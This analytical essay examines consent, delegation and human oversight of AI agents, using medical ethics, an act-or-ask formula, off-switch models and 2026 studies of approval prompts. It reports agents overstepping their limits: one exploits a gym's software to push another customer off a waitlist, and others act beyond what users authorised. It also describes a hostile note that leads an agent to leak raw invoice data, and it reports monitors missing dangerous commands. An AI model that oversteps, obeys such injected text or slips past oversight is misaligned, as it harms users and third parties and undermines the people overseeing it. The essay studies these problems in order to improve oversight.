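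The philosopher Gerald Dworkin has doubts about giving a physician blanket consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a remark of his that suggests one reason. If an architect ignores his wishes and builds a house he dislikes, he can move out, but he can't move out of his body. If that is the main worry, blanket permission should be less troubling for a travel booking than for surgery. But some things an agent can do with a person's mail are also hard to undo, such as sending a confidential document to a competitor.

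More specific consent doesn't fully solve the problem either. As the encyclopedia notes, the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill hold that there are logical limits to how specific consent can be. Any description of an action leaves something out. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed hasn't decided which thread the surgeon will use for the stitches, and however many details the surgeon adds, others remain. Similarly, with per-step approval, the traveller may approve "cancel booking" without having considered whether she will lose her frequent-flyer points. Forty prompts would give her narrower choices, but each would still leave some details to the agent.

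People can also give valid consent without predicting what the other person will do. In another of Dougherty's examples, a nurse tells a patient that the doctor will put a tube down her throat to take cells from her stomach. The patient thinks the nurse is mistaken and that the tube will carry a camera, but says she is happy with either. Dougherty thinks the patient has validly consented to the biopsy, even though she believes it won't happen, because she has both possibilities in mind and agrees to both.

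Consent is harder to judge when a person didn't have a possibility in mind. Dougherty imagines that Taylor asks to do something surprising to Cameron, who agrees. If Taylor then punches Cameron, Cameron can reasonably complain that they didn't agree to that. So even very open permissions have unspoken limits. Dougherty is less sure about a surprise that Cameron couldn't have imagined, such as pressure on a tendon that makes Cameron's fingers curl. He leans towards saying that Cameron hasn't really consented to this, although their wish for a new experience might still make it permissible. AI agents make such cases more common because they can find methods their users would never think of. The man who wanted to move up the waitlist for his gym class probably never imagined that his agent would exploit flaws in the gym's software. Even if he had told it to do whatever was necessary, it wouldn't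 be clear that he had agreed to that.

### What if the company treats the user fairly?

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer reject autonomous authorisation as the test of valid consent. They object that this test prevents people who lack substantial understanding from joining research, even when joining would probably fit their preferences. They argue that valid consent depends on whether the investigators treat the volunteer fairly. If the investigators explain the study honestly and give her a real opportunity to decide, her consent can be valid even though she has misunderstood part of it.

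This would make it much easier to give valid consent to an AI agent. The traveller wouldn't need to understand much about how the agent works, provided the company behind it described it honestly and didn't exploit her ignorance. It also directs attention to the company, which writes the permission screens and knows far more about the product than she does.

The difficulty arises when the company can see that its explanation has failed. Most people think a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should try again, even if the original explanation was excellent. A fairness theorist can agree that it would be unfair to carry on. But then fairness requires some attention to what people have understood, which moves the view closer to the one it was meant to replace. Meta's promise to make its permission prompt clearer after the keyboard incident would be a small example,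 since the company then knew that at least one user had misread it.

Whether the transaction is fair also depends on whose purposes it serves. Sreenivasan argued that a volunteer's ignorance of risks and benefits needn't invalidate her consent if independent reviewers had found that the trial was in her interests anyway. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replied that hardly any trials meet this condition. Even a trial comparing two standard treatments usually involves extra blood draws, scans or biopsies, which add risk for the volunteer to answer the researchers' question. The few studies that add no such procedures barely count as research.

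Bromwich accepts that people can consent to unknown risks, as they do when they volunteer to test a new drug. She objects to relying on someone else's assurance that an arrangement is good for the person consenting when it also serves other goals. The objection would also apply to an AI agent that booked good flights but favoured airlines that paid its maker a commission. The traveller's ignorance of how the agent chose would matter more than if it worked only for her.

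### Permission that she can take back

Many people don't want to make every decision themselves. Beauchamp and Childress discuss a study of 800 elderly Americans in which 28% of Korean Americans and 41% of Mexican Americans thought that patients should make their own decisions about life support, compared with 60% of African Americans and 65% of European Americans. The researchers recommended asking patients whether they want to decide themselves or leave it to their families. Beauchamp and Childress think this respects autonomy, because patients have a right but no duty to choose, and a decision to delegate can itself be autonomous. By the same reasoning, an agent could begin by asking the traveller how often she wants it to check with her.

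A person can delegate without giving up control by using a revocable waiver, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "waiveable waiver". A patient might ask her doctor to make decisions without consulting her on each one, unless she asks to take back control. The traveller might tell the agent, "handle it, and stop if I tell you to". Some rights may be impossible to waive, perhaps including the right to withdraw from a clinical trial.

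Its value depends on what happens when she tries to take back control. Beauchamp and Childress describe a 28-year-old man who decided to end dialysis and agreed with his wife and physician that they wouldn't restart it, even if pain or confusion made him ask. He did ask as he was dying, but they kept to the agreement, and he died four hours later. Beauchamp and Childress find this understandable but think the wife and physician should have restarted the dialysis, waited for his mind to clear, and then found out what he wanted, when he could have refused it again.

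The case for stopping first is even stronger with an AI agent. If the traveller misreads a notification and tells it to stop, she loses a few minutes. An agent that carries on because she seems confused may do something she can't undo. But a revocable waiver wouldn't have helped Summer Yue, because she had no working way to stop OpenClaw from her phone.

Revoking a permission also affects only later actions. If the traveller takes back control at action 24, she may be too late to save the ticket the agent gave up at action 23. A revocable waiver therefore protects her best when the steps are reversible or she hears about them in time. When the agent gives up a non-refundable ticket or sends a message to a client, the waiver protects her only if the agent announces the step first and waits long enough for her to object, which is close to asking for her approval.

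### What she needs to know about the agent

If the traveller is authorising an agent rather than 40 separate acts, her informed consent depends mostly on what she knows about the agent. Dougherty's requirement that people know the existence and rough size of major risks is a good starting point. She needs to know which accounts the agent can use and the worst it could do with them. She can understand this before the agent acts, and she may decide that rebooking a flight doesn't require access to her whole mailbox.

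The agent's reach gives the traveller an idea of how bad a mistake could be, but not how likely one is. She also needs the agent's error rate, including how often it does things its users didn't authorise. That rate should be measured under conditions like hers, since the way Yue's agent handled a small test inbox was a poor guide to what it would do with her real one.

She should also know whose interests the agent serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that patients tend to need more robust consent when the practitioner is unsupervised or has conflicting interests. If the agent's maker earns money from certain bookings or keeps the contents of her mail for its own purposes, she is authorising something different from an assistant that works only for her. She also needs to know how to stop the agent, whether she can do so from her phone, and which steps she can't reverse.

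The company that offers the agent is usually best placed to tell the traveller what the agent might do. Dougherty compares a researcher who gave a patient radium in 1900, when nobody knew its radioactivity was dangerous, with one who did the same in 2000 and kept quiet about the danger. Only the researcher in 2000 failed in a duty to disclose. Similarly, nobody had a duty to mention the traveller's old ticket before the agent found it. But if the company knew from other users' trips that its agent sometimes gives up non-refundable tickets without asking, it should have told her.

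## When should an agent stop and ask, if only outcomes count?

Suppose the agent has reached action 23 and found that rebooking the trip means giving up the old ticket. The traveller is in a meeting, so the agent has to decide whether to interrupt her. A consequentialist would say the agent should ask if asking has better expected results than going ahead. A short formula can express that comparison.

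### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The idea behind the formula comes from LookOut, a Microsoft research project that helped people schedule meetings, which Eric Horvitz describes in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to put something in her calendar. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked her whether she wanted an appointment, or filled one in for her to check.

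Horvitz chose between doing nothing, asking and acting by expected utility, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Acting becomes more attractive as the probability that the user wants the action rises. A question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action would, but a user who wants the action would usually rather have it without the question. Asking therefore tends to be best between two probability thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold and act without asking above the higher one.

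For the choice between acting and asking, four quantities are enough:

- p is the chance that the user wants the action.
- L is the loss if the agent takes the action and she doesn't want it.
- c is the cost of asking, including her time, the interruption and any delay.
- q is the chance that she stops an unwanted action if the agent asks her about it.

If the agent simply acts, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, she catches some of the unwanted actions and the expected loss falls to (1 − p) × (1 − q) × L, but she also pays c whether or not anything was wrong. Subtracting one from the other shows that asking beats acting when

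(1 − p) × q × L > c

The left side is the expected loss that asking prevents. The formula assumes that the user never refuses an action she wants, so wanted actions go ahead whether or not the agent asks, and their value cancels out.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that the traveller is happy to give up the old ticket, which cost €200, and that a question costs her €0.50, or about a minute of her time at €30 an hour. If she always catches a mistake (q = 1), asking is worth 0.01 × 1 × €200 = €2, so the agent should ask. If q is only 0.136, a rate from research on how people approve AI agents' actions, asking is worth about €0.27, less than it costs, so the agent should go ahead without asking. But if q stays at 0.136 and a mistake would cost €1,000, as a badly judged message to an important client might, asking is worth €1.36, so the agent should ask even though she would probably miss the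 mistake.

Under the same formula, an agent needs confidence p > 1 − c/(q × L) to act alone. With a fully attentive user and a question costing €0.50, the agent needs to be 90% sure if a mistake would cost €5, 99.75% sure at €200 and 99.95% sure at €1,000. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a similar scheme, in which an agent may act alone only if it is confident enough that the action is authorised, and graver actions require more confidence. In one of their examples, also a rebooked trip, the agent may proceed by itself if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. Otherwise it must refer the decision to a person.

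An agent can often take a smaller step instead of completing the task or asking. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Armesto and Kolb would let an agent place a hold on a fare without buying the ticket. The traveller's agent could hold a seat on the new flight and draft the note to the client, but leave the old booking alone until she is free. This reduces L without taking any of her attention, so a consequentialist should usually look for such a step before deciding whether to interrupt.

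### When the user's answers are unreliable

The formula leaves out the option of doing nothing. To include it, we need the value of an action the user does want. Suppose that giving up the old ticket would be worth €50 to the traveller if she wants it, perhaps because it resolves a clash between bookings, and that a mistake still costs €200. If she reads every question carefully, asking is the best option whenever p is between 1% and 99.75%. Even an action she is unlikely to want is worth proposing, because she will reject it if it is wrong.

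With q at 0.136, asking is best only when the agent is between about 78% and 98% confident in the action. Above that range, the agent should act without asking, since the user's answer adds so little. Below it, the agent should drop the idea without mentioning it, because a user this careless would probably approve it even if it was a mistake.

Users also refuse by mistake, which the formula ignores. A traveller who sees the word "cancel" in a notification may refuse out of alarm. She wants the action in 99 cases out of 100, so even a low rate of mistaken refusals causes large losses. If she catches every unwanted cancellation but also refuses slightly more than 3% of the ones she wants, the losses from those refusals equal the whole benefit of asking.

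### Each question can weaken the next

So far, c has covered only the current question. But if people pay less attention as questions accumulate, an extra question also lowers q for every later question. Its total burden is then c plus the protection she loses later.

Suppose asking a minor question would cost €0.50 and prevent €0.60 of expected loss. Ten more questions are coming, each about an action with an expected loss of €2 if nobody checks it, and asking this one would make the user 2 percentage points less likely to catch each of those mistakes. That adds 10 × 0.02 × €2 = €0.40 to the cost. The total is €0.90, so the agent shouldn't ask the question, though it would be worth asking if no others were coming.

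The effect is much larger across a whole task. Suppose only three of the traveller's 40 actions carry any real risk, with an expected loss of €2 each. If the agent asks about those three and she catches 90% of the mistakes, the questions prevent €5.40 of loss and cost €1.50. If it asks about all 40 and her attention drops so far that she catches only 13.6%, they prevent about €0.82 and cost €20. These invented figures show how asking more often can leave her worse off, even before counting the annoyance.

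Never asking about small things can also be a mistake. If each of the 40 actions has an expected loss of €0.40, no single one justifies a €0.50 question, but their combined expected loss is €16. Reviewing the whole plan once, for €2 of her time, would be worthwhile even if she caught only half the problems. This works only for problems the agent can foresee when it writes the plan. Similarly, Armesto and Kolb point out that an agent may have the authority to take certain steps individually but not in combination, so it has to check the sequence as well.

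The downside of asking also depends on when the agent asks and on what happens if the user doesn't reply. Horvitz found that LookOut's users wanted it to wait longer before offering help when they were reading a longer email. The program could learn how long a particular user tended to wait. If a user ignored a question, it withdrew the question and did nothing. That default was sensible for calendar entries, but if a fare is about to expire while the user is in a meeting, an agent that waits for her reply may lose her money.

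### How much freedom should an agent have?

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a principal decides in advance how much to leave to an agent who knows more than she does. Bengt Holmström began this work in the 1970s. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes his best-known model. The best decision for the principal is equally likely to fall anywhere within some range, and only the agent knows what it is. The agent always prefers a decision that is higher by a fixed amount, called its bias. The principal can't use payments to correct this, so she can only limit the agent's choices. Holmström showed that she should set a cap and let the agent choose freely below it.

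Suppose the right amount to spend on the traveller's new flight could be anything from €400 to €700, depending on what the airlines are offering. Without a cap, the agent would always spend €100 too much, perhaps because its maker earns a commission. The traveller's best cap is then €600. It restricts the agent whenever the right amount is above €500, and the right amount in those cases averages €600. If this bias were only €20, the best cap would be €680. If it were €150 or more, she would do best to fix the amount at €550 and leave the agent no discretion.

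In *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent* (2012), Semenov states Holmström's two general results. The agent should get more freedom as its preferences move closer to the principal's (the Ally Principle) and as it becomes better informed (the Uncertainty Principle). Both fit the act-or-ask formula, because an agent that shares the traveller's aims and knows her circumstances will more often choose what she wants, which raises p and makes asking less useful.

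Both results have exceptions. Semenov shows that if the agent may turn out to know nothing useful, the principal sometimes does best to allow a wider range of decisions than she would give an agent that always knows. That range has a gap in the middle. Anesi and Seidmann find that with only a few possible situations, a small increase in bias typically doesn't reduce the number of choices the agent should have. A principal may even prefer a less expert agent to a more expert one with the same bias. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) also reports that delegation can become less valuable when the agent gets better information. This happens when the principal's existing evidence favours the option the agent likes less.

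Having aims closer to the principal's is a safer reason for giving an agent freedom. In the 2024 model, a better-aligned agent never leaves the principal worse off, and Anesi and Seidmann agree that greater bias makes delegation less valuable. A form of the Ally Principle holds even when the principal doesn't know exactly what the agent wants. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) shows that if an agent's aims match the principal's on enough dimensions of a decision, she should leave it free on all of them. So a more capable AI agent doesn't automatically deserve broader permission, because the traveller would also need reason to think that it uses what it knows for her benefit.

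Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why keeping the right to decide may not give a principal much control. They distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A boss who knows little about a project can veto it, but she risks choosing something worse, so she approves whatever her subordinate proposes. An overloaded boss does this often and so approves many poor projects.

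Their model even contains a close relative of the act-or-ask formula. Let E be the chance that the principal learns which project is best for her, and e the chance that the agent finds out what the projects are worth. Her favourite project earns her B, while the agent's favourite earns her on average only a fraction α of that. If we hold both people's efforts fixed and compare her payoffs with and without the right to overrule the agent, that right is worth

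E × e × (1 − α) × B

Here E corresponds roughly to q. If the principal rarely has time to investigate, her right of veto is worth little, just as a question is worth little if the traveller doesn't read it.

Aghion and Tirole also argue that a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so the boss may gain by giving up her veto. This probably matters less for AI agents, which don't get discouraged when users reject their suggestions. Another of their arrangements applies better to AI agents. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal reviews the result afterwards, reversing it only if the mistake does more harm than the reversal would. That would suit the traveller's clashing meeting, which she can move back with one message, but not the non-refundable ticket.

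### An agent that is unsure what its user wants

Computer scientists reached a similar rule by studying when a machine would let a person switch it off. In the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. It can act immediately without asking her, announce the action and wait for her answer, or switch itself off. The robot is designed to do what is best for her but is unsure what that is.

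If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better whenever the action might be either. Its gain is the smaller of the possible benefit and the possible loss, each multiplied by its probability. For the traveller's ticket, those are 0.99 × €50 = €49.50 and 0.01 × €200 = €2, so waiting gains €2. This matches the act-or-ask formula with q = 1, because the human in this version of the game never errs. The gain shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain that the human wants the action.

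The model also covers a human who makes mistakes, though fewer of them when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the value of the action follow a bell curve, its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures how unsure it is. E[π′] is how much more likely the human becomes, on average, to allow the action as it gets better for her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her answers reflect her interests. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

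Deferring to a person helps less as she becomes less reliable, and eventually it does harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car should not let the toddler switch it off. With the traveller's numbers, if she refuses a wanted cancellation only 0.7% of the time, waiting still gains about €1.67. If she refuses it 27% of the time, waiting is about €11 worse than acting. A person who approves everything is also unreliable, but this does less harm because the agent does what it would have done anyway and she loses only the cost of the question.

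Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. An overconfident robot was hard to correct, while an under-confident one deferred so much that it achieved little, so designers can't solve the problem just by making agents very unsure of themselves. Some uncertainty does seem essential, though. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot with no uncertainty won't leave its off switch alone.

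The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which is rarely true of someone who has handed over a task. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

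| User's system | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks but can't tell her which code it has. She does best to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. The old code can do little damage, so the agent does better to use what it knows than to rely on her answer when she doesn't know which code it has.

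More generally, if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can safely decide alone. So if the agent can tell the user everything it has learned, she can decide. The traveller's answer to "Cancel booking?" is much less informative than her answer to "Cancel the old ticket and lose €200?", so the wording of a prompt affects q as much as her attention does. But Garber and colleagues also found that a little extra communication can lead the agent to defer *less* under the best policy. They assume throughout that asking has no downside, and note that earlier work showed the original off-switch results depend on this assumption. If asking does have a downside, a sufficiently confident agent has reason to act alone.

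### The value of choosing and of being spared a choice

So far, the only benefit of asking has been that it prevents mistakes. People may also care about making a decision themselves. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people develop judgement by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who always lets others choose for her may get good results but become less able to run her own life. On this view, a consequentialist should count the exercise of choice among the good effects of asking.

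Not every choice has that value. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people often have good reasons to leave decisions to someone they trust. They may be busy, know little about the subject, or dislike taking responsibility. He weighs the burden of making decisions against the harm from errors. He thinks that forcing someone to choose when she would rather not can itself be paternalistic, since it overrides her own view of how to spend her time. He is more favourable to asking when people's tastes differ widely, when they would learn by choosing, or when they have reason to distrust whoever would otherwise choose for them.

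We can add this to the formula as v, the value the user places on deciding for herself. Asking is then better than acting when (1 − p) × q × L + v > c. If the traveller enjoys choosing where to stay, v may be several euros, and the agent should show her some hotels even if it could predict her choice. For the choice between two identical trains, v is probably negative, because she would pay a little to avoid the question.

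An answer can also help with later decisions. If a traveler says her agent may always warn clients about delays, it needn't ask next time. LookOut kept learning from its users in this way. A question may therefore be worth asking someone who travels every week, even if it wouldn't be worth asking for a single trip.

### Where would the numbers come from?

The formula's precision depends on numbers that somebody has to supply. Horvitz let users set the values of the different outcomes or just choose the two thresholds. That respects the user's view of what matters, but few people could put a figure on the harm of an awkward email to a client. The "allow", "ask" and "never" settings that Yan tested are a rougher version of the same thing. A user who chooses "never" for spending money is in effect treating the loss as too large for any level of confidence to justify.

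If the company sets L instead, it could set it too low without intending any harm, because frequent prompts make its product look clumsy while the traveller bears most of the cost of a lost fare. A consequentialist also has to count losses to other people. The man whose agent removed another customer from a gym waitlist might have gained from it, so an L based only on his losses would leave out hers. Asking him wouldn't have protected her unless he cared about her place in the queue.

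The agent usually has to estimate p, and a small error can change its decision. Suppose it believes there is a 99.9% chance that the traveller wants to give up her ticket, when the true figure is 99%. It will value a question at €0.20 instead of €2 and go ahead without asking. Such errors are likely, since current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they have the facts wrong, according to Tomašev and colleagues. This overconfidence may keep the agents that most need to ask from noticing that they should.

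*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten AI models on 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Presenting the same decision in equivalent formats changed how often a model chose to act by between 4.2 and 52.5 percentage points, depending on the model, which suggests that the models lacked stable estimates of what the user wanted. When the stakes were higher, some models acted much less often, while one didn't change its behaviour. Some of the paired scenarios differed in more than the stakes, but the models still diverged on the better-controlled pairs, where higher stakes lowered the rate of acting by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

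People don't supply an obvious standard either. Three computer-science students labelled the same 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79. A developer could still improve p by recording how often users later reverse an agent's actions. But users can't reverse mistakes they don't notice, so that record would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

### Does the sum leave out what she is owed?

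Suppose the agent has handled dozens of similar trips for the traveller and correctly estimates a 99.99% chance that she wants it to send the note to her client. Even if a mistake would cost €1,000 and she would certainly catch it if asked, asking is worth only €0.10. Under the formula, the agent should send the note without asking. A deontologist will object that predicting her permission isn't the same as having it. In the formula, her actual answer matters only as a way of finding out what she wants, unless she also values being asked.

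Pochampally likewise treats permission as a separate reason to ask, which can apply even when the agent knows all the facts. Some of his paired scenarios keep the context and the proposed action the same and change only whether the user requested that action. In one, the user either tells the agent to move a meeting to 3 pm or asks it only to look for conflicts in her calendar. When the user had not requested the action, every model became 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act. In 8 of the 12 unrequested cases, most human annotators would still have acted.

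A consequentialist can explain the models' caution without mentioning rights. A user who asks only about conflicts has given less evidence that she wants the meeting moved, so p is lower. Some consequentialists would give the agent a firm rule against unrequested actions, because they don't trust it to weigh the outcomes correctly each time.

The role of q is harder to defend. The less carefully a user reads questions, the less useful her answers are, and the more often the formula allows a confident agent to act without her. Suppose a user with poor eyesight often misreads prompts about her bank account. A consequentialist would first want larger type or a spoken question, since either might raise q. But if nothing helps, under the formula the agent should stop asking her about payments it is fairly sure she wants, while it keeps asking a customer with better eyesight about the same payments.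 Many people would think she has just as strong a claim to be asked about her money.

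## Does approving each step protect the person?

A question from the agent protects the traveller only if she reads it and refuses when something is wrong. In 2026, several research teams measured how often people stop bad requests, and their results ranged from about one in seven to about three in four.

### One dangerous command

The largest study comes from a company explaining a change to its own product. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and Claude Code asked for their permission as it went along. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether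 the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.)

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve a dangerous command. The automated check used in auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Neither stopped the other 110. Willison pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

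The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it planted the command at a random point, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue is a plausible cause. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of the software practitioners admitted they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

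Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. This is limited evidence of carelessness, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. A plan gives them more to disagree with, and someone may reject one because she prefers another approach rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the rejections show that these users are willing to say no when they look at what the agent proposes. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

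People describe their own habits more favourably. In the survey, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, and only 20.6% said they approved them by default. The survey covered different people from Anthropic's testers, so the figures don't strictly conflict. But a person can read a command carefully and still miss what is wrong with it.

### What people gain when they stop clicking

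Removing the prompts seems to save a lot of time. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Its *Running auto mode in production* also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The longer runs are close to what the feature is designed to produce. The gain in output matters more but is harder to interpret, since adopters may already have had more work that suited auto mode, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

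Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe each harmful action was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if the approval prompts worked well.

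The experiment has limits too. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at stake, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester also saw one clearly dangerous command, so we learn little about subtler mistakes such as giving up the traveller's old ticket.

The automated check has more trouble with those. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had taken more initiative than its user wanted. The check was selective, blocking only 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary use. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't obviously agreed to let the agent overwrite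 the code's shared history. So the check was weakest on the scope of consent, which is the traveller's main problem. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for subscribers on several plans. Many of those subscribers don't write software, and the company notes that its data come only from Claude Code.

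### Rules written in advance

Yan studied people outside the software industry. In August 2026, 113 of them each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day, in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a ride to the airport and wrapped up the trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, such as booking the ride for $35. The other seven were overreach:

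- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- posting publicly about the trip
- reading the user's bank transactions
- reading the user's private messages

One group of 34 participants approved or denied every action. For another 44, an AI model reviewed the actions first, allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participant. The remaining 35 wrote an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of Yan's four categories before the day began.

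People who set their own limits in advance blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% under per-action approval and 54% under automated review. In Yan's adjusted comparison, advance limits blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses.

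The main reason is that the rules decided very little. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules stopped 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133, or 67%. The group that approved everything individually approved 40% of the same seven actions. Yan can't explain the gap. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because the people who had written rules saw only the actions those rules sent back, but their approval rate was higher for each of the seven actions. Perhaps having written rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much they were stopping.

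People also approved actions similar to ones they had earlier ruled out. Before the task, some answered "never" when Yan asked about such actions, but later chose "ask" as their rule. When 56 of these actions came up, they approved 24. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, or they may have clicked without thinking.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But when Yan included the time spent writing the rules, the total time fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. A longer trial might show a clearer saving, because people write the rules only once.

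The study was a simulation with no real money or messages. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

A more basic difficulty is that Yan judged overreach against the assigned task, not against what the participant wanted. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance" and says yes has arguably authorised it. In the group that approved every action, 30 of 34 people accepted the call to the airport, which is hard to see as a failure of protection. Yan's results show how well each design held the agent to the original request, which is slightly different from how well it protected the user. The results for private messages are more worrying. Only 35% of those who approved every action let the assistant read them, compared with 74% of the people whose own rules had sent the question back to them.

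### Why the two studies disagree

Per-step approval looks nearly useless in Anthropic's study but like the best of three options in Yan's. Part of the conflict arises because "automated review" means something different in each study. Anthropic's check blocks actions, while Yan's reviewer could only let an action run or refer it to the participant, so its score of 54% mostly measures how people answered. The reviewer referred all seven overreach actions. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

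One likely cause of the remaining gap between 13.6% and 60%, for people deciding by themselves, is the wording of the prompts. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, whereas coding agents often show the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

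Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the effect of wording directly. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. Neither the recipient nor the file name looks wrong. People who saw only a short description of each action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it added the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done. It was lowest, at 24.2%, when the prompt also stated the combined effect, for example that the attachment had been built from raw invoice rows. (The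 difference between the last two could be chance.)

Better prompts took longer to answer. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 with the stated effect, and participants found the work more demanding. They also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. At 33 seconds each, the traveller would need about 22 minutes to review her 40 actions, which is perhaps enough time to rebook the trip herself.

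But wording can't be the whole explanation, because even the people who saw only a short description stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

| Study and type of prompt | Requests per person | Bad requests | Bad requests stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, prompts in a coding session | Varied, sometimes over 50 | 1 | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 12 | 6 | 45% |
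| Yan, every action in plain language | 18 | 7 | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect stated | 12 | 6 | 75.8% |

In the two smaller studies, people met a bad request every two or three prompts, and judging requests was their whole job. Yan told participants to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding work, and their single bad request came among many routine ones. People probably check more carefully when they keep finding problems, though none of these studies varied only the rate of bad requests. The traveller would be closer to Anthropic's testers, because only a few of her 40 actions carry any risk and she wants to get on with her day.

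### Can people get better at this?

Clearer prompts may not be enough if overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at it, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues. An agent produces more than its user can read, so she starts approving by habit. She then gets less practice at judging the work and loses track of what the agent is doing, which leaves her poorly prepared to notice when something goes wrong. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation, meaning that the more a system can do by itself, the less ready its operator is to step in when it fails.

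Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could also make the agents worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, a tired user who accepts anything fluent will teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

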